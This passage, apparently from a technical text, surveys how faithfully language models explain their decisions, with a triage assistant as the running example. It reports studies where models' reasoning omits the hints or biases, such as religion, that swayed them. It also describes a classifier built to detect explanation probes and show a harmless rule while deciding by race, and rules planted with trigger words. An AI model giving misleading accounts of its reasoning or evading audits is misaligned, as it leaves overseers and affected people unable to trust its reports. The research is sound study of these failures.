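The contributions add up to 1.8, so the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-1.8}) \approx 0.86$. Durability is the driver, even though efficacy has the largest weight, because the drugs differ by two levels on durability and only one on efficacy. If the model answers "A. Efficacy.", its stated reason doesn't match the driver. Efficacy may still be a sensible answer to the slightly different question of which attribute matters most in general.

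Across all themes and settings, the regression predicted 80.4% of the choices on the test problems. A rule that weighted all attributes equally predicted 69.2%, so the models weighed the attributes in a fairly regular way. But the attribute they named matched the driver in only 61.0% of answers. In a fresh conversation, the same models scored how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute on which the options differed matched the driver 61.3% of the time, about as often as the named attribute did.

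The models didn't name attributes arbitrarily. In two control themes, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, and the models named these in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers.

Even so, naming one of the chosen option's advantages at random would have matched the driver nearly as often as the stated reasons did. Options often have only one or two advantages, and the driver is always an advantage of the predicted option. In the cases where the regression predicts the choice correctly, a model that guessed this way would match the driver about 59% of the time if it always chose the option with more advantages, and about 77% if the number of advantages did not affect its choice. Both estimates assume that all levels are equally likely. The real models matched the driver in at most $61.0/80.4 \approx 76\%$ of these cases.

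The thinking setting improved the match between stated reasons and decisions for three of the four models in every theme. On software, GPT-5-mini's match rose from 61.7% to 77.2%. Ministral's match got worse in every theme, but its choices also became harder to predict.

A better test is to change the options and check whether the choice changes. In three of the non-thinking settings, the researchers collected 314 cases in which the stated attribute differed from the inferred driver. Removing the inferred driver from both options changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the stated attribute changed it in 36.0%. When the researchers instead set the attribute to "medium" for both options, the choice changed in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively.

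Some of these choices would have changed even if nothing had been removed, since about 27% of pairs of answers to the same problem disagreed across different orders, letters and repeats. But this instability affects both kinds of removal, so the difference between them is still good evidence that the inferred drivers usually mattered more than the stated attributes. The stated attributes may often have influenced the choice too, but less strongly.

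### The regression is only a model of the behaviour

When the regression and the stated reason disagree, the regression could be wrong. Freedman and Toni treat it as a reconstruction rather than direct access to the truth, and checked it in several ways.

The first check used two other formulas. One allowed a two-level difference to count for more or less than twice a one-level difference. The other looked up the choices for each exact combination of differences, so that attributes could interact. In the main themes, these formulas gave the same driver as the regression in 96% and 93% of cases, respectively, and the match with stated reasons stayed between 60% and 61%. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the choice of formula.

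The stated attribute differed from the driver more often when the driver was less clear. In the worked example, durability beats efficacy by only 0.2, and a small error in the weights would reverse their order. The mismatch rate was 42.0% in the quarter of answers with the smallest gaps between the top two attributes, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest. Part of that difference is probably automatic, because an option with a single advantage has a large gap and leaves only one sensible reason to state.

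The removals are the strongest reply because they test the driver on new choices, but they can't rule out every error in a particular case. Suppose a model decides by efficacy in half its runs and by safety in the other half. The regression would give both attributes moderate weights and identify the same driver for every run, while the model might correctly state efficacy in some runs and safety in others. The regression is therefore better evidence of what usually drives a model's choices than of what drove a particular choice.

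### Counterfactuals from the model itself

A counterfactual explanation is easier to check, because it predicts that a specific change to the case would flip the model's decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can produce such explanations for their own decisions. An explanation had to be *valid*, meaning that the change flips the decision when the model sees the changed case in a new conversation, and *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would flip it.

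Suppose the assistant rates patient A "immediate" at any systolic pressure below 92 and "urgent" at 92 or above, with everything else in his note unchanged. Only the statement "He would have been urgent at 92" is both valid and minimal. "He would have been urgent at 120" is valid but greatly overstates the change needed. "He would have been urgent at 80" describes a smaller change but is false, because the assistant would still rate him "immediate".

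It is usually impractical to find the smallest change to a text, because there are too many possible texts. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three simple prediction tasks with two to four features each, covering income, house prices and heart disease. Each had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, so they could ask a model about all of them and locate its decision boundary exactly. They measured an explanation's *excess distance*,

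$$d(z, z') - d(z, z^*),$$

where $z$ is the original case, $z'$ the model's counterfactual and $z^*$ the nearest case with the opposite decision. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1, the full span of the dataset.

When the researchers asked for a counterfactual, the models usually gave a valid one that changed the input far more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but they overshot by 16% of the span on income, 42% on house prices and 50% on heart disease. When asked what would put a house above \$1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. An owner learns little from that answer, because a much larger house would be expected to be worth more.

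When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The best any model did on any task was to find a smallest sufficient change in just under 32% of cases. None of the seven models reliably produced changes that were both sufficient and as small as possible on any of the three datasets.

An unstable decision boundary could have caused these failures, because a model can't accurately describe a boundary that moves. To check this, the researchers ran Llama 3.3 70B on 50 rewordings of the income task. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. This rules out instability as the main cause for that model on that task, but not for the other six models.

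Difficulty with the distances doesn't explain the failures either, since the three reasoning models picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time. A more likely cause appeared in 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning texts on house prices, which described the decision as some outside system's and never addressed what the model itself would answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

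Larger models seem to do better on one of the two requirements, validity. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked each of ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that its own classification of them would change. The share of edits that achieved this rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits were fairly close to the original texts, but the researchers couldn't check whether smaller ones would have worked.

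One of the study's prompts told the model to identify the key evidence before editing. With this prompt, the edits fell more often on passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, but they flipped the decision less often than edits made with other prompts, so they were less faithful as explanations.

Both studies used models that are now old, so newer ones may do better. Either way, a hospital can find where the model's answer changes by testing it on a graded series of blood pressures, instead of relying on the model's guess.

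### Tests of written reasoning

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's chain of thought is often unfaithful, even though it comes before the answer and so seems more likely to be faithful than a reason written afterwards. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always A, or suggested a wrong answer to the model. Models followed these cues, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned the cues and instead justified the wrong answer on other grounds.

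In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic edited the model's written reasoning instead of the question, cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer usually changed on some tasks, but on others it stayed the same almost regardless of the edits.

In 2025, another Anthropic team tested models trained to reason at length. The team put hints to the answer into prompts and looked at the cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

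Several studies from 2026 repeat or extend these tests. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave hints to open reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hints 69.7% of the time when a language model judged the texts, but 82.6% of the time with an automated method based partly on keywords. Because the choice of judge alone changed the result by 13 points, comparing either rate with the 2025 figures would tell us little. The models acknowledged hints that exert social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking a rule. That is a concern for triage, where a nurse might add "I think she can wait" to a note.

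A model's visible answer can also differ from the text it writes while thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two, after keyword counts in a companion study suggested a gap. A nurse who reads only the answer may miss an influence that the thinking text mentions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models follow misleading hints less often. If a model ignores every hint, the tester has no cases to examine, but the model's stated reasons could still be unfaithful in ordinary decisions.

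*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) checks whether the answer depends on each written step. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, while some models trained specifically for reasoning depended on their steps much more. The paper calls unnecessary steps "decorative", which seems too strong. A step that repeats a patient's blood pressure may be unnecessary because the model can also read the number in the patient's note, but blood pressure could still have driven the decision.

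Models can also calculate without writing down the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) let models produce meaningless filler before answering. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 45.8% to 57.0%, but made little difference to GPT-5.2. Since the filler contains no reasoning, the extra calculation must have happened inside the network. A written chain of thought may therefore leave out part of the calculation behind the answer, even when everything in it is true.

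### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model suggested facts that might affect the decisions, and others helped produce two versions of each application that differed in one of those facts. The researchers reported a fact as an unstated influence if changing it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

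Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval, and it didn't cite religion in either. Over 2,500 applications, it approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. In pairs where the decision changed, the model cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of responses.

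A single pair is weak evidence because the model answered each version only once and its answers vary. The difference of 3.7 points is about 93 approvals. The published significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. Most of these changes were probably due to chance, so reasoning that didn't cite religion may have been accurate. That makes the 12.4% hard to interpret, but the surplus of 93 is too large to be chance. Even if every mention of religion fell among those 93 decisions, the reasoning for about half of them would still not mention it.

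In the same task, two Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 percentage points more often, but did not mention the tone in their stated reasons. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts far more often than the other models, sometimes to say they were irrelevant. Training for reasoning made little difference in the one direct comparison, between QwQ-32B and a related model without that training.

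The researchers also tested their method by giving a model secret biases, and the method found 85% of them. The seven models in the main experiment are now old. Most of the individual effects were between 2 and 6 points, so stated reasons could still be right about what mattered most in a typical application.

### Reasons that help predict the next decision

The best evidence in favour of stated reasons comes from the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to decide cases such as whether a patient has heart disease and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar real case, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

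$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is $0.09/0.30 = 0.30$. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so every model's explanations helped on average. They helped most with diabetes cases (0.43) and least with moral dilemmas (0.06).

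Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women. The stated reason was that it avoided active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the four men.

To test whether the models' explanations drew on self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had a higher NSG in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from sensible arguments for the answer, which any capable model could supply, and only a small part from access to the model's own decision process.

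This comparison is close to what Wang asks for before crediting a model with explaining human decisions. Under Wang's standard, researchers should state exactly what the explanation is about, rule out systems that merely produce good rationales, use evidence suited to the claim, and limit the claim to the tasks and people tested. For triage, a suitable claim might be that low blood pressure moves chest pain patients up this hospital's queue. The evidence would come from changing the blood pressure in those patients' notes, and the claim wouldn't extend to children with fever.

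Some researchers argue a rationale that helps its reader understand or contest a decision counts as an explanation for that purpose. This standard is reasonable for a tutor explaining why others chose as they did, but a refused loan applicant needs a reason that faithfully reflects how the decision was made. Others point out that people's reports of their own reasons are unreliable too. Wang replies that psychologists treat such reports as data to be tested, and that models' explanations deserve the same caution.

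### Whether reasons survive rewording

A tester can apply the stability test to reasons as well as decisions. The assistant names the most important fact in each of 200 notes, before and after rewording, and the tester looks only at the notes whose decision stayed the same. Suppose 186 decisions stay the same, and the named fact changes in 40 of those notes, or 22%. Suppose also that when the tester resubmits the original notes unchanged, 196 decisions stay the same and the named fact changes in 20 of those notes, or 10%. Rewording then accounts for roughly 12 of the 22 percentage points.

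If rewording a note changes the stated reason but not the decision, both reasons may still be true, because the new wording may have changed which fact most influenced the decision. The tester can check by removing each named fact in turn from both versions of the note. If the same fact matters most in both, one of the stated reasons named the wrong fact. A reason that stays the same proves even less, because an assistant that always names blood pressure would give the same reason for both versions whatever influenced its decision.

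Existing evidence on whether stated reasons match decisions is indirect. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, pairs of answers to the same problem agreed on the choice 73.3% of the time and on the stated attribute 62.4% of the time. The reasons were less stable than the choices, but the versions differed in order, letters and sampling, not in wording. Part of the gap is also expected because there were two options to choose from but four attributes to name.

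*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) used paraphrases to test small text classifiers that don't write reasons. It compared the classifiers' numerical attributions, and the stability score fell slightly after paraphrasing even where the predicted label stayed the same. For BERT on film reviews, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095. Language models that write their reasons may behave differently, so a hospital that shows such reasons to nurses would have to run the test on its own notes.

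## Attributing a decision to parts of the input

A single-pass model gives no reasons, and the reasons that other models write can't be assumed to be accurate. A tester can instead remove parts of the note, run the model again and record how much its output changes. An attribution method then divides that change among the parts. The methods differ mainly in which parts they remove together, and this choice matters whenever a note contains more than one reason for the same decision.

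### Two warning signs

Suppose a note contains two warning signs, a seizure that won't stop and a blood pressure of 68/40, and the assistant answers "immediate" if either is present. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of "immediate" when the note contains only the parts in $S$. For simplicity, assume $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains at least one sign and 0 otherwise.

*Leave-one-out* removes each part in turn from the full set $N$:

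$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

If the tester removes either the seizure or the blood pressure from the note, the other sign is still enough to produce "immediate". Both signs therefore get an attribution of 0, although nothing else in the note supports the decision.

*Shapley values* avoid this by also testing each part without the others. Imagine adding the parts to an empty note one at a time and crediting each with the change it causes when it arrives. The Shapley value is a part's average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ parts, it is

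$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If the seizure is added first, it raises the probability from 0 to 1, and adding the blood pressure changes nothing. In the other order, the blood pressure accounts for the whole increase. Averaging the two orders gives each sign $\frac{1}{2}(1) + \frac{1}{2}(0) = \frac{1}{2}$.

Hu, Chau and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* that Shapley values are the only way of sharing credit that meets four conditions. The values add up to the difference between the output for the full note and the output for the empty one. A part that never changes the output gets zero. Two parts that always make the same difference get equal values. If an output is the sum of two others, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

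With 20 parts there are over a million versions of the note, so programs run a sample and fit a formula to the results. LIME draws versions at random, writes $z_i = 1$ if part $i$ is present and 0 if not, and chooses the attributions that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Bigl[v(z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i\Bigr]^2 + \alpha \sum_i \phi_i^2.$$

The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the full note, and the term with $\alpha$ keeps the attributions small. The choice of $\pi$ affects the result. With $\alpha = 0$ and equal weights for all four versions of the example, each sign gets an attribution of 0.5. If the weights are instead 1 for the full note, 0.5 for each version with one sign and 0.1 for the empty note, each sign gets 0.2.

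KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, uses the same kind of regression without the $\alpha$ term. It fits the full and empty notes exactly and weights every other version by

$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts present. With these weights, the regression gives the Shapley values exactly if it covers every version, and estimates them otherwise.

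Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. If the assistant required both signs for "immediate", each would again get one half. The two rules differ in their *interaction*,

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

which is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ when either sign suffices and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ when both are necessary.

### Saturation

Real models rarely return a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but they often come so close that removing an important fact barely changes it. The probability has then *saturated*, and the *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, show the change more clearly. In an example from Delaunay, removing one of two warning signs lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, but it lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, which means the odds fall from about 90 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

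A tester can compute any of these attributions on log-odds from the same runs. This helps only if removing one sign still changes the model's log-odds. Log-odds also magnify tiny differences between small probabilities. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 50% to 91%, though the smaller rise would never affect a patient.

### What "confidence" measures

Many single-pass models return a further number called "confidence" alongside the probabilities. Delaunay compared it with the probabilities in 600 predictions from four open models of up to 9 billion parameters. It always matched the formula

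$$c = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy. For patient A's probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the formula gives 0.632. The largest model, Clef-27B, uses $(\max p - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$ instead, which would turn the same probabilities into 0.844.

Neither formula accounts for how often the model is right, so a confidence of 0.63 doesn't mean that 63% of such answers are correct. The top probability is a better starting point, but it needs checking too. On triage notes, the smallest model's top probability averaged 0.78, but only 64% of its answers were right.

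Confidence is also a poor output to attribute to parts of the input, because it can stay the same when the decision changes. If removing the warning signs reversed patient A's probabilities, so that "non-urgent" had 0.896, the confidence would still be 0.632, and the signs would seem to have had no effect.

### Why one patient stands above another

An explanation of patient A's place in the queue has to compare him with the other patients. An attribution of his score alone can include factors that don't affect the order. If everyone waiting is in severe pain, for example, pain raises every score but leaves the order unchanged.

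For a score that is a weighted sum, Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, splits the difference between two scores by attribute, much as the regression on the drug choices did. With weights $w_f$ and patient A's values $x_{Af}$,

$$s_A - s_B = \sum_f w_f\,(x_{Af} - x_{Bf}).$$

Suppose the hospital has the assistant rate breathing, circulation and pain from 0 to 3 and adds up the ratings with weights of 2, 3 and 1.5. The last three columns show what each attribute contributes to the difference:

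| | Weight | A | B | C | A over B | A over C | C over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | −4 |
| Circulation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | +9 | +9 | 0 |
| Pain | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +3 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| **Total** | | 14 | 4 | 4.5 | +10 | +9.5 | +0.5 |

Circulation puts A ahead of both women, but the other contributions depend on who is being compared. Pain favors him over B but favors C over him. In the last column, C is ahead of B only because pain slightly outweighs trouble breathing, which would probably worry a doctor.

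Cheng also turns the contributions into shares by dividing each one's absolute size by the sum of the absolute sizes. Pain has $4.5/8.5 = 53\%$ of the influence on the order of C and B, and breathing has 47%. Cheng proves that this is the only rule under which splitting an attribute in two keeps its total share fixed and divides that share proportionally between the parts. The result assumes that both parts favour the same patient. If breathing's −4 consisted of −6 for oxygen and +2 for breathing rate, their absolute sizes would add up to 8, and breathing's share would rise.

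The contributions are no longer unique if attributes interact. Suppose a score multiplies severity by a risk factor. One patient has severity 2 and risk factor 3, for a score of 6, and another has 1 for both, for a score of 1. If we raise the second patient's severity to 2 and then the risk factor to 3, severity adds 1 point and the risk factor adds 4. In the reverse order, severity adds 3 and the risk factor adds 2. Shapley values average the two orders, giving 2 points to severity and 3 to the risk factor. This is a reasonable convention, but others are possible.

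#### Direct comparisons

When a model compares two notes directly, it may not produce separate scores to subtract. Hu and colleagues explain such comparisons with a function $g(A,B)$, which is positive if the model prefers A and satisfies $g(A,B) = -g(B,A)$, so whatever favours A counts equally against B. They remove the same attribute from both items at once, which gives one value per attribute. Ordinary Shapley values for the two notes joined together would give two values for an attribute such as blood pressure, and these could change with the order of the notes.

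A language model doesn't automatically satisfy the condition on $g$, because it may favour whichever note comes first. If $\ell(A,B)$ is the log-odds of choosing the first note when A is first, a tester can use

$$g(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\ell(A,B) - \ell(B,A)\bigr],$$

which cancels a constant preference for the first position. Unlike score differences, this approach also works for circular answers, and comparing the attributions for the three pairs can show where the circle comes from.

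#### A place in a whole list

As *RankSHAP* (2024) points out, Shapley values need a single number as output, but a ranking is an ordering. The tester therefore has to choose a number to describe the ranking first. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) offers separate attributions for an item's rank, its place among the top $k$, and its preference over another item. These can differ for the same patient. For example, a fact that raises a patient from ninth to fifth affects their rank but not whether they are in the top three. According to *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024), work on attribution often doesn't clearly define what makes one feature more important than another.

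The choice of comparison also matters when a model returns a single prediction. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) explains a house's price relative to another house, chosen either at random or for its similarity. The second option compares similar houses, much as a human appraiser does. For a waiting patient, the most useful comparison is probably the person just ahead in the queue. The explanation should state which comparison it uses.

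### Checking an attribution

An attribution can be wrong, so testers check whether the highest-ranked words really affect the output. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability when they remove those words, and *sufficiency* is the drop when they keep only those words. If $p(x)$ is the probability of the chosen answer for note $x$, and $x_k$ contains only the top $k$ per cent of its words, then

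$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus x_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(x_k).$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose removing the top fifth of the words from patient A's note lowers the probability from 0.896 to 0.35, while keeping only those words gives 0.85. The comprehensiveness is 0.546 and the sufficiency 0.046.

Delaunay averaged both measures over five values of $k$, from 1% to 50%, for the smallest model, Tev1 with 0.8 billion parameters. On the three-level triage question, comprehensiveness was 0.433 for leave-one-out, 0.464 for LIME and 0.453 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.056 for a random ranking of words. Sufficiency was slightly negative for LIME and KernelSHAP, so on average the top words alone gave a higher probability than the whole note.

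These measures use the same kind of deletion as the attributions, so if the model reacts strangely to broken sentences, both will reflect that. The measures also don't show whether the words are sensible medical reasons. In the same audit, about half of the words KernelSHAP ranked highest were in the sentences with clinical warning signs, compared with a third for a random order. Leave-one-out did slightly better, at 55% to 56%.

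### Rules planted in advance

A stricter check needs cases where the tester knows what drove the decision. Delaunay created 86 such cases by adding an artificial rule to the question. One rule required the model to answer "immediate" whenever a routine note contained a code word such as "velvet", whatever the symptoms. Other rules applied when a note contained either of two words, any of three, or both of two. Some notes also contained a decoy. A good attribution method should rank the code words highest.

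The check works only if the model follows the rule. Each case came with two questions. The smallest of the five open models followed the rule in 34% of its answers, and the other four did so in 88% to 97%. Delaunay then tested the attribution methods on the four smaller models, using only answers that followed the rule. The table shows what share of the k top-ranked words were code words, where k is the number of active triggers in the rule.

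| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One code word and a decoy | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The results fit the example with two warning signs. Leave-one-out does well when every code word is necessary and badly when one can replace another. It doesn't fail completely in the second case, because removing one of several code words still changes the model's probability a little.

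Using log-odds instead of probabilities made almost no difference to these results, but it helped with interactions, which show whether either word is enough or both are necessary. For rules with two alternative words, the Shapley interaction index (an average of the interaction $I$ over different sets of other words) recovered the rule in 23 of 28 answers when computed on probabilities and in all 28 when computed on log-odds. With three alternatives, it recovered the rule in 16 of 28 answers on probabilities and 25 on log-odds. Where both words were necessary, probabilities did better (100% against 92%) because log-odds magnified small fluctuations in probabilities near zero.

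Log-odds were not always the best choice for finding single words either. One 9-billion-parameter model gave probabilities close to 1 on attempts to hijack an AI system. When KernelSHAP used log-odds, 23% of the top-ranked words were typical attack words such as "ignore", compared with 9% when it used probabilities. With plain leave-one-out, the share was 33%.

The audit is a single-author preprint, and its triage notes come from templates. The table covers 148 answers, but the published compliance rates imply that the four models followed the rules about 529 times, so the recovery rates may describe only a subset. Code words are also easy to identify because a single word causes the whole effect. A method that finds "velvet" may still do poorly on a judgement that depends on a patient's age, medication and history together.

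#### The cost of an explanation

Delaunay reports that an explanation based on 512 versions of a note takes 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on the fast single-pass models. The same explanation takes about 15 seconds when answer-letter probabilities are read from an 8-billion-parameter language model, and 4 to 41 minutes when that model writes its answers. The shortest times look optimistic, because even the fastest model handled at most 40 requests a second. At that rate, the 280 or more requests left after removing duplicates would take about 7 seconds, which a nurse could still wait for, unlike 41 minutes.

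For such an explanation, the tester should ask one question per request, as the audit did, because other questions in the same request can change the answer.

### Broken sentences

Deleting "68/40" from a nurse's note leaves "blood pressure with cold, clammy skin", and the model may react to the odd wording as well as to the missing fact. Deleting a "not" is worse, because the note then states something false.

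Testers can replace a word with a placeholder instead of deleting it, but the resulting text is also unnatural. In Delaunay's test on short logical inferences, using placeholders instead of deletion lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness score from 0.658 to 0.584. Delaunay takes this as evidence that models handle placeholders badly, but the score could also be higher with deletion because deleting a word does more damage to the sentence.

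Removing whole clinical facts instead of single words produces more natural notes. Replacing a low blood pressure with a normal one does too, but it measures a different effect, because a normal reading, unlike a missing one, is evidence against an emergency. The tester also has to decide which replacement values are realistic given the rest of the note. Hu and colleagues describe a long, unresolved debate over this choice.

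A developer could hide how a model makes decisions by exploiting the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule when it detected these inputs. LIME's and SHAP's explanations often pointed to the harmless rule.

### Different attributions for the same decision

Sampling makes attributions vary even for one model and one note, though more runs reduce this variation. Delaunay compared KernelSHAP's word rankings from 512 versions of each of ten texts with those from 1,024. The rank correlation was 0.84 for multiple-choice questions and 0.81 for yes/no questions, and the rankings shared 82% to 84% of the words in their top fifth.

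More runs don't help if the models themselves differ. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained a French language model to separate opinion pieces from news reports. They repeated the training on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training. The resulting models had similar accuracy, but their explanations varied, even for articles on which the models agreed. A simpler model based on features of the text gave the same explanation every time but was less accurate.

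The study used a small, older model and traced relevance back through the network instead of deleting words, so the amount of variation may differ for current decision models. Bogaert and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the distribution of explanations across equally good models. That makes sense for a claim about what opinion pieces have in common, but an applicant who is refused a loan needs the attribution for the model that refused it. That attribution can be faithful even if another model would have reached the same decision for other reasons. The lender has to keep that exact model, because explaining the decision with a retrained one could give the wrong reason.

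### From weighted words to a reason

One of Delaunay's notes describes a woman who has been seizing for over five minutes and has a blood pressure of 68/40 with cold, clammy skin. KernelSHAP assigns scores of 0.27 to "seizing", 0.22 to "emergency" and 0.09 to "clammy". "Emergency" comes from the opening sentence, about her arrival at the emergency department. The attribution may be faithful, since the small model may really have reacted to that word, but a nurse could hardly use it as a reason. A developer would learn that the model responds to a word that could appear in any patient's note.

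*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) notes that an explanation's usefulness depends on what its audience needs. For a nurse or patient, a program should at least add up the attribution values for "68", "40", "cold" and "clammy" and present the total as a single sign of shock.

Scores that add up still don't show how the facts combine. For the two warning signs at the beginning, "seizure 0.5, blood pressure 0.5" is correct but doesn't show whether either sign alone would have been enough. "Either the seizure or the low blood pressure alone would have made this immediate" is more useful, and the tester can check it by running the note without the seizure, without the blood pressure, and without both.

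## Designs that make the properties easier to meet

If a hospital's assistant fails one of these tests, its developers can try to fix the problem without waiting for a better language model. They can change how many times they query the model, how they combine its answers, how they train it, or how much of the decision they leave to it.

### Averaging

The simplest change is to submit each case several times and average the scores. Suppose the score in run $i$ is

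$$s_i = u + b + e_i,$$

where $u$ is the patient's true urgency, $b$ is an error that every run shares, and $e_i$ is a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Variances of independent errors add up, so the average of $n$ independent runs has a random error with variance $n\sigma^2/n^2 = \sigma^2/n$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The shared error $b$ stays the same. With $\sigma = 0.20$ and $b = 0.15$, the typical total error, $\sqrt{b^2 + \sigma^2/n}$, falls quickly at first and then hardly at all:

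| Runs | Random error | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Runs that all use the same note share the effect of its wording, so averaging them does not remove it. With $m$ wordings and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the random part is $\sigma_w^2/m + \sigma_r^2/(mr)$, where $\sigma_w$ is the spread between wordings and $\sigma_r$ the spread between runs. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.20. Running one wording 25 times leaves a random error of 0.11, while running 25 wordings once each leaves 0.045 with the same number of runs. For a single-pass model that always returns the same numbers for the same input, only new wordings reduce the error.

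Majority votes on labels have the same limitation, because they make the assistant more stable even on cases where it is usually wrong. The majority of 25 independent runs is right 85% of the time on a case where each run is right 60% of the time, but 15% of the time on a case where each run is right 40% of the time.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's movements against a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five paraphrases of each instruction reduced contradictions and errors in every model tested, but didn't eliminate them.

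Some designs require unanimity instead. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had a language model list the risks of an AI system for different groups of people, and kept a risk only if it appeared under every paraphrase that produced any risks. Most candidates were labelled "not a risk", which the researchers attribute to this strict rule. Such a rule would be dangerous in triage. If the assistant recognises an emergency under 95% of wordings, and its misses are independent, all six wordings in a set recognise it only 74% of the time. The rule is also less stable than using a single wording, because two fresh sets of six would give different results 39% of the time, compared with 9.5% for two single wordings.

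Averaging scores preserves sensitivity. If a drop in blood pressure raises the score by 0.3 in every run, it also raises the average by 0.3, and the reduced noise makes the change easier to detect. But averaging makes the score harder to explain. Ten runs with a chain of thought produce ten texts, none of which describes how the program reached the average. An attribution based on 512 versions of a note takes 5,120 requests if each score is an average over ten wordings. Averaged answers can also form a ranking even when the separate answers don't, so the hospital has to test whichever version the nurses will use.

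#### Both orders of a pair

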